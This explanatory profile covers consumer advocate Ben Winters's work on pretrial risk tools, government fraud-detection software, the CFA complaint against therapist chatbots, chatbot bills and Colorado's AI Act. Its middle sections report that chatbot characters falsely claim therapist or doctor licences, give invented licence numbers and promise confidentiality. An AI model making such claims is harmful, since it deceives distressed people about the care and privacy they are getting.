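# Ben Winters on consumer protection, state AI laws and federal preemption

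## Ben Winters's career and his investigations at EPIC

Ben Winters is an American lawyer who works on privacy, artificial intelligence and consumer protection. Since 2024 he has directed work on AI and data privacy at the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), a national association of non-profit consumer organisations. He thinks governments should regulate AI for the harm it does to people now. In his view, much of this only requires enforcing existing laws, but where those fall short, states should pass new ones and Congress should not stop them. He has since acted on these views in a 2025 complaint against chatbots that pose as therapists and in the fight over Colorado's AI Act. He formed these views in an earlier job, where he mostly asked public agencies for records of the software they used on people.

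Winters studied communication at SUNY Oneonta and law at Cardozo in New York. According to a speaker's biography from CPDP, a data protection conference, he interned as a student in the internet bureau of the New York attorney general. He then joined the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research centre founded in Washington in 1994 to draw public attention to privacy and civil liberties. In January 2021 he was an Equal Justice Works Fellow there, on a programme that places lawyers in public interest jobs. He later became senior counsel and led EPIC's AI and Human Rights Project.

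He left EPIC for the Civil Rights Division of the Justice Department. He was an attorney advisor in its policy section and worked on algorithmic harm, according to the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) staff page *Ben Winters*. Kristen Clarke, who then led the Division, listed in a speech the civil rights laws it could use against biased algorithms. These laws covered housing, credit, employment and disability, and none was written for software. CFA reported hiring Winters in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). He also teaches at the law school of the University of the District of Columbia.

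### The legal ideas

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair and deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers, and unfair if it causes them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by any benefit. The section is useful for Winters's purposes because it does not mention technology, so a company that exaggerates the accuracy of an algorithm breaks the same rule as one that exaggerates the power of a vacuum cleaner. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency, enforces Section 5, and state attorneys general enforce similar state statutes. In April 2021 the FTC warned companies that selling or using racially biased algorithms violates the Act. EPIC recorded the warning in the news file of its *AI and Human Rights* project.

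Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 because it has no private right of action, a provision that lets an injured person go to court without waiting for a regulator. Many state consumer laws have one. EPIC's *AI & Human Rights*, the current page of the same programme, treats such provisions as essential to any AI law. Business groups commonly oppose them because they lead to more lawsuits.

Much of the dispute concerns automated decision systems, which are software that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home, a benefit or bail. The word "substantially" is important because agencies often insist that a human made the final choice.

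Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can do this by statute, within constitutional limits, by setting either a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets minimum protections that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require more. A ceiling forbids states to go further. When Congress regulated commercial email in 2003, it displaced most state rules, including stricter ones, and left states mainly their laws against falsity and deception. A person can therefore favour a strong federal AI law but oppose making it a ceiling.

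### Pretrial risk scores

In July 2020, EPIC published *Liberty at Risk*, a report on the scores courts use when deciding whom to release before trial, and updated it that September. Legal Examiner, a legal news site, credited Winters with creating the report.

A pretrial risk assessment tool estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Its developers search a large set of old cases for facts that correlated with those two outcomes and give each fact a weight. Some facts are static, such as past convictions and arrests, while dynamic ones, such as employment, housing, drug use and mobile phone ownership, require an interview. The tool in Washington, D.C., uses 43 factors.

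A court officer enters the facts and the tool adds up the points. A local table, called a decision matrix, then converts the total into a recommendation. Suppose an earlier missed hearing counts for two points, a pending charge for one and a past conviction for one. A defendant with all three has four points. If the county's matrix assigns supervised release to anyone with three to five points, the judge sees that recommendation and may follow it or not. Statistics can be used to set the points for each factor but not the cut-offs, because those depend on how much risk the county will tolerate in exchange for how much liberty.

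EPIC surveyed state practice between September 2019 and July 2020, partly through records requests, because no official list existed. One of its concerns was validation, which means checking a tool's predictions against what defendants actually did. EPIC's table is more favorable to the tools than its summary, because the entry under "validation study" is simply "yes" for most states. The quality of those studies is a better reason for criticism. Developers had often tested a tool on national data and never on data from the county that used it. Idaho's version of one questionnaire, used in prisons and on parole, had studies from 2002 and 2015 but no regular or local ones. Mississippi law required a new study every three years, and EPIC found none published.

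Even a good validation study does not show that a tool is unbiased, because the tools predict arrests rather than crime, and arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who offends. If two groups offend equally often and police arrest one of them twice as often, a tool that forecasts arrests perfectly will rate that group as twice the risk and still do very well in a validation study. EPIC argued that this is how racially skewed arrest data becomes racially skewed "offense" data. Some questionnaires also cover a person's circumstances. The Idaho form, for example, has entries for reliance on social assistance, a high-crime neighbourhood and criminal friends.

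There is also a difficulty that would remain if policing were perfectly fair. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had once promoted these tools and gave them up in 2020, set it out in the Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020). In Washington, D.C., about 11% of people released before trial are arrested again, and only 1% are arrested for a violent crime. Take 1,000 released defendants at those rates, and imagine a tool that flags 80% of the people whom police will go on to arrest and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. (The accuracy figures are invented for illustration.)

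| Outcome predicted | Will be arrested | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 110 | 88 | 89 | about 50% |
| Arrest for violence | 10 | 8 | 99 | about 7% |

The tool is equally good in both rows, but it does much worse in the second because violence is rare, so even a small error rate among the harmless produces far more false alarms than there are dangerous people to find. The score is still informative, since a flagged defendant in the second row has a 1 in 13 chance of a violent arrest, compared with roughly 1 in 450 for the rest. But most people would probably say that a 1 in 13 chance is not enough to hold someone in jail.

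Defenders of pretrial risk assessment tools compare them with what they replaced. In *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers traced the tools' spread to a growing agreement that American jails held too many people awaiting trial, who made up about one in five people behind bars. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the widely used Public Safety Assessment, told Legal Examiner that the real injustice is money bail, under which dangerous defendants can buy their release if they are rich, while harmless poor ones stay in jail. Defenders add that judges are notoriously inconsistent, while a formula treats identical records the same way.

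This is a serious argument, and EPIC did not fully answer it. A formula also makes its errors consistently, and judges who may override it can bring back the old inconsistency. But the proper comparison is between courts that use a score and courts that don't, and EPIC's report has little evidence of that kind. Kentucky, which is often cited, adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2013, and The Intercept (2020) reported that neither the number of people released nor the racial disparities changed. But Kentucky had already been using its own tool, so the result is evidence that the new score was no better than the old one, and we can learn little from it about judges working without a score.

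EPIC's argument against secrecy was stronger. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged a sentence of six years in prison and five of supervision that rested partly on COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings its maker protects as a trade secret. He argued that he could not contest the score without seeing how it was calculated. The state's supreme court urged caution with such scores but upheld the sentence because the score was not its only basis. Idaho, by contrast, passed a law in 2019 that made the data and records behind pretrial tools public, gave defendants access to the calculations in their own cases and ruled out trade secrecy as an objection. EPIC wanted that law copied nationwide, with regular independent evaluation and local tailoring added. Winters told Legal Examiner, "We do not condone their use", a stricter position than EPIC's recommendations, which set conditions for using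 the tools.

In January 2021, he took the same concern beyond the courts and testified in Washington state for SB5116. The bill would have required public accountability reports on every automated decision system the state used and banned AI profiling with significant legal effects.

### Screened and scored in Washington, D.C.

The capital had no accountability reports of that sort either, so EPIC compiled the inventory itself. Its staff spent 14 months on legal research, interviews and freedom of information requests. They filed more than 20 requests, according to Digital Government Hub's *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia*, a summary of the resulting report. EPIC (2022) listed 29 automated tools when it announced the report that November. Another Digital Government Hub summary reports that more than 20 agencies used them.

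Winters spoke on EPIC's panel about the investigation, and in October 2022 he published a survey of legal definitions of automated decision systems under his own name. The headline figure of 29 depends on the definition used. The inventory on the project's web page, *Screened & Scored in D.C.*, includes an algorithm that screens applicants for public housing and a questionnaire that helps decide which homeless people get help first, but also speed cameras, a fingerprint database and a set of interactive charts about schools. The figure therefore counts automated tools that inform government decisions, broadly defined, rather than systems that make decisions about people themselves.

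FraudCaster is closer to that description. The D.C. Department of Human Services bought it to find fraud among households that receive food aid. EPIC obtained the vendor's specification, the *FraudCaster Master Design Document* (Pondera Solutions, 2022), which is marked "proprietary and confidential" on every page.

The department supplies its records of households, shops and purchases. Pondera, owned by the information company Thomson Reuters, adds data from its parent's CLEAR database, which draws on more than 60 sources, including criminal records, addresses and social media. The software then checks each household against a list of alerts. Some alerts flag something plainly wrong, such as a purchase after the recipient's death. Others flag fairly ordinary behavior, such as checking the card balance 12 or more times in 12 months, changing mailing address twice in a year, or traveling 25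 miles or more and then making a $100 purchase at a big-box store.

Each alert has a tier, from "Potential for Fraud/Risk" down to "Informational Data Point". An algorithm combines the number, variety, rank and tier of a household's alerts into a score from 0 to 100, and investigators see the highest scores first. Pondera put the balance checks and shopping trips in a middle tier labelled "Needs Review". Nothing in the design cuts off anyone's food aid automatically, and a caseworker can clear a household from the list. Problems are more likely to arise later, when the algorithm is adjusted. Pondera planned to base the adjustments on completed investigations, which would largely involve households that the algorithm had already given high scores.

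The specification lists what goes into the score but not how the score is calculated. In its analysis of the company, EPIC noted that Pondera publishes no error rates and that it was unclear whether Thomson Reuters could obtain and sell the data that governments handed over. EPIC (2021) reported, based on the records, that Thomson Reuters had offered the department a free trial of CLEAR to encourage it to sign quickly. Four other D.C. bodies, including the public schools, had not answered EPIC's requests when it put its documents online.

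MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that EPIC asked the city to explain its systems publicly and told agencies not to rely solely on the results. Without error rates, neither EPIC nor the department's clients could tell whether the cheats FraudCaster caught outnumbered the honest people it harassed.

### From the records to a federal complaint

In January 2024, EPIC asked the FTC to act against Thomson Reuters in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024). The complaint cited a finding by California's Legislative Analyst that a Pondera product had wrongly flagged 600,000 legitimate claims for unemployment benefits, with an accuracy of 46%. If accuracy here means the share of flags that were right, the product flagged about 1.1 million claims in all. The state had asked Pondera to review 10 million claims in December 2020, according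 to StateScoop's *Automated public-benefit fraud detection used by states subject of new FTC complaint*.

That figure can be applied to food aid in Washington only with care, because California used a product sold under a different name, for a different benefit, during a wave of pandemic fraud. EPIC stated in a footnote that it "believes" the underlying system is the same. It may well be right, but only the company could confirm it.

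EPIC applied old statutes to AI, alleging violations of Section 5 of the FTC Act and of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that governs the accuracy of files on consumers. It also argued that official statements on AI, including the OECD's principles and a White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", are "established public policies" that the FTC may weigh when it judges unfairness. This last argument is the weakest, because the FTC Act lets the agency use public policy as supporting evidence but not as the primary basis of a finding, so the case depended on the false flags.

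Winters's contribution is visible in the remedies EPIC sought: an investigation, an injunction and the deletion of the model itself, so that the company could not pay a fine and keep selling the same software. EPIC cited the FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and a 2022 working paper on model deletion by Jevan Hutson and Winters as authority. The FTC normally keeps investigations confidential and does not have to give complainants a decision, so the public may never learn what happened to a petition like this one. This is the practical case for private rights of action, which let people take companies to court themselves.

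### *Generating Harms*

ChatGPT shifted the focus from AI used in government offices to AI available to anyone with a phone. In May 2023 EPIC published a report called *Generating Harms*. Winters was one of its eight contributors and one of its four editors, and he alone signed the introduction.

*Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2023) sorts the harms that generative AI can cause using two existing classifications. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove distinguish physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini adds loss of opportunity and social stigma, in which she includes loss of liberty and increased surveillance. Both classifications group harms by the type of injury, regardless of the technology that caused it. This is useful to lawyers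 because courts award remedies for injuries, and it shows that much of the supposedly new damage already has a legal name.

One example is a phone call in which a scammer uses a clone of a relative's voice to beg for bail money. Another is the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. In 2018 someone put her face into a pornographic video to discredit her, and strangers then published her address and threatened her with rape and death. Fergusson and colleagues used the example of pornographic deepfakes to show a gap in the law. Many American statutes on non-consensual pornography required an intent to harm, which a person may not have had if they made such a video for amusement and never expected the victim to see it.

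The evidence on scale was weaker. The report quotes an estimate that consumers lost $39.5 billion to scam calls in 2022, but this covers all scam calls, and nobody had separated out the share that involved AI.

In his introduction, Winters called for bans on high-risk uses, measures against disinformation, disclosure that allows informed consent, and stronger consumer protection agencies. He regarded the rapid release of chatbots as proof that self-regulation had failed, and he set aside AI's "existential" dangers as "speculative long-term risks". The chapters recommend more specifically that Congress outlaw deliberate deception about elections and pass the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have limited companies to the personal data they reasonably need. They also recommend that the FTC impose a similar limit by rule. The privacy bill was an odd choice in May 2023, because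 it had lapsed with the previous Congress that January.

Two of the warnings came true quickly. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in a cloned voice of President Biden urging them not to vote in the state's primary, much like the scenario in the report's case study on the 2024 election. Winters's preference for existing law worked well for the calls. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on robocalls already covered AI voices. Existing law was not enough for sexual deepfakes, a growing problem, because it left a gap over intent. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers the publication of such images of adults when they cause harm, even if the publisher intended none.

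EPIC also submitted the report to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had directed NIST to draft guidance, and NIST asked for public comment. In its February 2024 comments, EPIC (2024) urged that developers collect less personal data and accept more transparency and oversight, and it attached *Generating Harms* as an appendix. That July, NIST published a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI that covers several of the same subjects, including privacy, false information and harmful bias. It is impossible to tell from the outside how much EPIC influenced the guide.

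## The 2025 complaint against therapist chatbots and the bill that followed

In June 2025 Winters applied the method of the Thomson Reuters petition to consumer products. The method is to test the software, find old laws it seems to break and ask the authorities to enforce them. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) is a complaint against Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and Meta AI Studio, a similar service linked to Instagram. Winters signed it for CFA, and another 21 groups joined, including EPIC, Public Citizen and a health workers' union whose members include psychologists and social workers.

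The complaint is dated 10 June, but Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025) gives the filing date as 12 June. It went to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and the District of Columbia. Including the boards was shrewd because they keep the registers of licensed therapists and can quickly check a claimed licence without knowing anything about AI.

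### Who writes a character's words

Anyone can make a character on Character.AI or Meta AI Studio, and neither company requires people who create therapist characters to be therapists. On Character.AI, the creator fills in a single screen with a name, tagline, description, greeting, voice and search tags. On Meta AI Studio, the creator describes what the AI does and what makes it unique in up to 1,000 characters, and Meta's software suggests a name and tagline. Advanced settings let the creator write a welcome message, suggest opening questions and add instructions for certain situations.

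The company's large language model generates each reply by predicting likely next words from the description, the conversation so far and the patterns in its training text. Calling a character "therapist" steers the model towards what therapists would write. Because therapists are usually licensed, the model can produce a false "yes" when a user asks about a licence, even if nobody intended it.

### What CFA's testers found

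CFA tested the most popular therapy character on each site. Meta's was called "therapyy". When the tester asked about its licence numbers, the chatbot offered to give them directly or through a "secure link", which led to a page that did not exist. It then supplied licence details for Washington, D.C., New York, Maryland and 33 other jurisdictions. It also described the conversation as completely confidential and compliant with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

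Character.AI's chatbot was called "Therapist" and had the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy). It claimed two counselling credentials but refused to give a number, falsely saying that professional ethics forbade it. It also promised confidentiality except under subpoena, which made the promise sound more like a real therapist's.

In the most telling test, CFA used a "Trauma therapist" character that it had created on Character.AI and described as unlicensed. The character still claimed to be licensed in North Carolina, gave the licence number 5255 and named the state's social work board as the issuer. The board's online register listed nobody under that number. The tester had begun by expressing relief at finding a licensed therapist and asking for licence numbers, which invited a false answer, so the test is poor evidence of how often characters claim licences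 unprompted. But a distressed person might well ask in the same way, and the correct answer was in the character's description.

Character.AI's "Therapist" character had 46 million interactions, and the site offered around sixty therapy characters besides the three that CFA named. Two of Meta's therapy characters had 2 million and 1.3 million interactions. These figures measure interactions rather than people, and one frequent user could account for thousands if the sites count every message.

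Character.AI also tried to bring users back by email. After CFA's testers stopped chatting, the company sent them emails promoting ten therapist characters, and was still sending them 18 days later. The subject line was a notice of a message from the therapy bot, and the preview included some of the character's text but not the disclaimer that appeared on the site.

CFA ran only a handful of conversations, too few to estimate how often the chatbots make false claims. But the tests show that the claims were easy to elicit and that the companies could have prevented them. ChatGPT claimed neither a licence nor confidentiality when CFA tested it, and Character.AI already blocked some characters, including Superman and Adolf Hitler.

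### Four allegations and Section 230

CFA alleged that the characters falsely claimed licences and experience and falsely promised confidentiality, that their output broke the companies' own terms of use, and that the warnings to users were inadequate. It presented these as possible violations for each authority to examine under its own laws, chiefly those against unfair and deceptive practices and against practising medicine without a licence.

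The confidentiality allegation is the strongest because a regulator can judge it without deciding what counts as therapy. Character.AI's privacy policy let the company use messages to train models, create products and market its services, and Meta's policies were about as broad. The allegation about terms of use is the weakest. The clauses CFA quoted restrict what users may do. Meta's terms forbid users to solicit professional advice, so, read literally, a user who confides in a therapist bot is breaking the rules. Character.AI's terms forbid users to submit content that seeks to provide medical advice, which would cover the character's creator. It is fair to doubt that a company promoting therapist characters is serious about such a rule, but few people read the terms, so few can have been misled by them.

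The companies' most obvious defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online platforms from liability for content provided by others, but not for content they helped to create or develop. CFA argued that a character's replies have no relevant human author, since the creator controls only the greeting and a few preset responses, and the model generates the rest. CFA's trauma therapist character is the best evidence for this. Its creator wrote "unlicensed", but the model still generated a claim to be licensed, so the falsehood cannot have come from the creator.

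The argument works less well for "Therapist". Its tagline describes it as licensed, and the conversation quoted in the complaint opens with a paragraph of credentials that reads much like a creator's greeting. If a user typed those words, Character.AI has a reasonable claim to immunity for them, but a much weaker one for the promise of confidentiality, which the chatbot made in reply to a question. A court might have to go through such conversations line by line.

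### Disclaimers, fiction and free speech

In 2026, after Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a company spokesperson said that users create the characters, that the characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that every chat has prominent disclaimers (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*).

The disclaimers that CFA saw a year earlier were not prominent. The "Therapist" chatbot carried a warning that it was neither a real person nor a licensed professional, but the warning was in smaller type than the tagline claiming a licence and disappeared after the first few messages. Meta warned only that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate. American regulators judge deception by the overall impression on a reasonable consumer, and a disclaimer in small print seldom makes up for a false claim in a headline.

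A better defence is that the characters are fictional. An actor who plays a doctor does not practise medicine, and many of Character.AI's users surely know they are playing a game. But this defence works only if both sides treat the conversation as fiction. Someone who asks whether the licence is real has stopped playing to check, and the characters answered that question by giving licence numbers.

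The free speech defence is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the suicide of a teenager who had used it heavily. The judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. CFA read the ruling more broadly, as establishing that the First Amendment does not cover such output. Even if higher courts decide that the output is speech, the First Amendment does not protect misleading claims that a business makes to sell a service. The companies would have to show that a character's claim to hold a licence is part of a story rather than a sales pitch.

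### Pennsylvania's lawsuit

The complaint's effect is hard to trace. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies and Meta, to report on how their companion chatbots affect children, but this was a general study that did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The following May, the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* discussed the complaint but mentioned no reply from the FTC. Several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit, which predated the complaint, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

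Pennsylvania went furthest, suing Character Technologies in the state's Commonwealth Court on 1 May 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a test much like CFA's. A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", a character with about 45,500 interactions. He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired, and it brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid number.

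The state relied on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone to practise medicine, or offer to, without a licence, rather than on an AI law or even its consumer protection law. The Act allows the state to get an injunction without showing that anyone was hurt, so it avoids the question of causation that makes lawsuits over suicides so difficult. A lawyer told TechTarget that other states could follow, using their own licensing laws, if the case succeeds, and predicted that the company would invoke Section 230.

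The wording of Pennsylvania's petition may help the company there, because it accuses Character Technologies of "allowing" a character to pose as a doctor, which sounds like hosting someone else's content. Emilie's public description, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient", also reads like an invitation to role-play. The state's best evidence is again the licence number, which appeared only when the investigator asked about his own state.

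Winters hoped that the suit would be the "first in a long line of actions". CFA did not claim to have prompted it, and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* credited an investigation by the state's own AI task force. The state asked for a preliminary injunction, but the company's bankruptcy has since complicated the case. Character Technologies filed on 12 October 2026, and the court approved rules for bidding on its assets on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reported that Disney had already agreed to buy some of them.

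Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but governments enforcing health and safety laws are exempt, so Pennsylvania can probably continue its suit. If the buyers remove the therapist characters, there may be nothing left for a court to forbid. The sale also bears out CFA's warning about confidentiality, because the messages of people who believed they were confiding in a therapist may pass to a new owner. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, asked for protections in any sale because the company holds private conversations about users' mental health.

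### Other chatbots and the state bans

Other companies' chatbots behaved like those of Character.AI and Meta. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how the newsroom Spotlight PA gave lists of symptoms to ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Characters on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) provided false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when asked. On some sites the reporter had to write the doctor's description himself. The fiction defence is stronger in those cases, because users who have just created the character are less likely to believe it is a real doctor.

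Several legislatures have gone beyond addressing false claims and banned therapy chatbots themselves. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. CFA's complaint could not have prompted the first two bans, because Nevada's governor had signed one days earlier and Illinois lawmakers had already passed theirs.

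The evidence for a complete ban is mixed. CFA's complaint cited a Stanford study in which language models gave responses that stigmatized people with mental illness and responded badly to some critical conditions. But in a Dartmouth trial published in 2025, people who used a chatbot designed for therapy improved more than people on a waiting list. A law against false credentials would stop "Emilie" but allow chatbots like the one in the Dartmouth trial. Winters chose that narrower approach when he helped draft a bill of his own.

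### The People-First Chatbot Bill

In January 2026, CFA, EPIC and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, released the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill for state legislatures written by one person from each organisation (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). It covers every system that simulates conversation, for adults as well as children, and everyone who creates, distributes or makes available such a system.

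One section of the bill prohibits the conduct described in the complaint. A provider may not use any word in a chatbot's advertising, interface or output to imply that the output comes from a licensed professional, that it is equivalent to a professional's advice, or that the chat is confidential. Because the rule covers output, a provider could no longer blame the creator of the character. Users must also be told that they are talking to a machine before the first reply, every hour after that and whenever they ask.

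The bill's limits on data go well beyond the complaint. Providers could not sell chat logs or use them to target advertising. They could train models on an adult's chats only with specific consent, and never on a minor's. Police would need a wiretap warrant to read the logs. Providers would also have to assess their chatbots monthly for risks of harm and publish information about them, under rules written by the attorney general.

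Attorneys general, district attorneys and cities could enforce the whole bill. It also includes a private right of action for breaches of the data and disclosure rules, with damages of at least $5,000 for each data violation. Plaintiffs in privacy cases often lose because they cannot prove a concrete loss, so the bill declares a data violation an injury in itself.

The liability clause is the most radical part of the model bill. It makes a provider liable for any injury that its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care, and does not mention a defect. Winters and his co-authors compared chatbots to a charger that starts a fire and an airbag that fails to open, but manufacturers are generally liable only when a product is defective, so a carmaker is liable for the faulty airbag but not for every crash. The clause clearly covers a chatbot that encourages a suicidal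 teenager, and it might also cover sensible exercise advice that ends in a torn muscle. Judges could narrow it by interpreting causation strictly, but a cautious company might stop its chatbot from discussing health.

### From the states to Congress

By July 2026 legislators had introduced the model bill in Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). CFA named no state that had enacted it. New Jersey followed in October. Giella's *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026) reported that one committee had approved the bill by five votes to one, with one abstention, and that it was before a second committee in mid-November.

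Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, both Democrats, introduced a federal version on 9 July. U.S. Congress' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) keeps most of the model bill and adds protections for minors. Providers would have to disable features that create an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence, compulsive use or serious harm, and would owe at least $250,000 if a violation led to a death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency. If a customer asked for a human, a business would have to transfer them to one in the United States.

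| Provision | Model bill | House bill | New Jersey bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on keeping chat logs | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| What a user can win for a data violation | $5,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater | Up to $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater | Actual damages |
| Liability for injury despite reasonable care | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last section of the House bill leaves in place any state law that protects users at least as well as the bill does, so New Jersey could keep its shorter limit on chat logs. Winters praised the bill's "straightforward enforcement mechanisms". Its supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, so suing chatbot companies appeals to some conservatives as well.

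Opponents of state chatbot laws worry most about how many there are. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots that year. Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that a patchwork of state rules would complicate compliance without protecting children. She preferred parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. However, McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology companies were trying to write the states' safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

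A model bill partly answers the objection that state laws create a patchwork, because states that copy it end up with the same law. But the three versions already set three different limits on keeping chat logs, and no legislature has finished amending them yet. A company could comply with all three by deleting chat logs after two years. Compliance would be harder if states disagreed about what a chatbot may say.

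## Colorado's AI Act, the 2025 moratorium and the executive order

Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law on automated decision systems, and a year later Congress nearly stopped every state from enforcing such laws. Winters has defended the Colorado law more fully than any other law. It is also his opponents' favourite example of what states do without restraint.

### One rental application under the 2024 law

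The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "consequential decisions" about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. It applied if AI made the decision or was a "substantial factor" in it, meaning its output helped someone decide and could have changed the result. A company was not exempt just because an employee clicked "approve". Developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination by the software.

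Suppose a woman applies for a flat in Denver. The landlord, a company with 80 employees, uses screening software that scores applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing anyone below 60. The software gives her 52 because it confuses her with someone of the same name who was once evicted, and the letting agent turns her down.

Under the 2024 law, the developer would already have told the landlord what kinds of data trained the software, what its known limitations were and how it had been tested for discrimination. The landlord would have run a risk management programme and completed a yearly impact assessment documenting what the system does, whom it may harm and how the harm is reduced. Before deciding, the landlord would also have told the applicant that software would play a part. After refusing her, it would have had to give its main reasons, explain how much the score contributed,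 and disclose the type and source of the data. She could then have discovered the eviction, corrected the record and appealed, to a human if technically feasible.

She could not have demanded trade secrets such as the scoring formula, and the landlord would not have had to keep the flat empty while she appealed. The law gave her no private right of action and left enforcement to the attorney general. A landlord with fewer than 50 employees could usually have skipped the risk programme and the impact assessment, but would still have had to provide the notice, the reasons, the correction and the appeal.

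Federal law already lets tenants dispute errors in a screening company's report. The impact assessment was a bigger change. An applicant can recognise a false eviction in her own file, but she cannot tell from one refusal whether the software marks down everyone from certain neighbourhoods. Checking that requires access to all the files.

### Was it narrow and cheap?

In *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* (2025), Winters and Kara Williams, a law fellow at EPIC, argued that the Colorado law covered only life-altering decisions, did not apply to spell-checkers or shopping recommendations, and required "very little" of companies. They added that companies had a year and a half to prepare and could use one compliance system for several states, because other states were largely copying Colorado.

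They were mostly right about the scope. The law exempted spell-checkers, calculators and video games by name, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. But one section went further than they acknowledged, requiring almost any AI meant to interact with consumers to be identified as AI unless that was obvious. In saying that most AI companies would be unaffected, they also overlooked the landlords, employers and lenders who would do much of the paperwork.

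They gave no figures for the cost. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House hearing that European businesses spend about 40% of their IT budgets on complying with regulations, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican*. That figure covers all regulation, so it is little help in estimating what the AI Act would cost a Colorado landlord.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. In his letter, he objected that the law judged AI by its results, regardless of intent. This was less new than he implied, because housing and employment law already prohibited some practices for their effects alone, and the Colorado law's definition of discrimination covered only what was already unlawful. By May 2025, Polis supported a federal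 moratorium that would have suspended the law.

### Colorado replaces its law

Legislators first postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department went to court over it. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled on the suits. This is consistent with Scace's account if the April order only paused enforcement and did not decide whether the law was valid.

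CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports two years of attempts to rewrite the law. The bill that succeeded took two weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it was introduced on 1 May, passed its final votes 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, and was signed by Polis on 14 May. The 2024 law never took effect. The table shows what the Denver applicant would have had under the 2024 law and what she will have under the new one from 1 January 2027.

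| Protection | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes, with an exception for small landlords | No |
| Notice before the decision | Given directly to her where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
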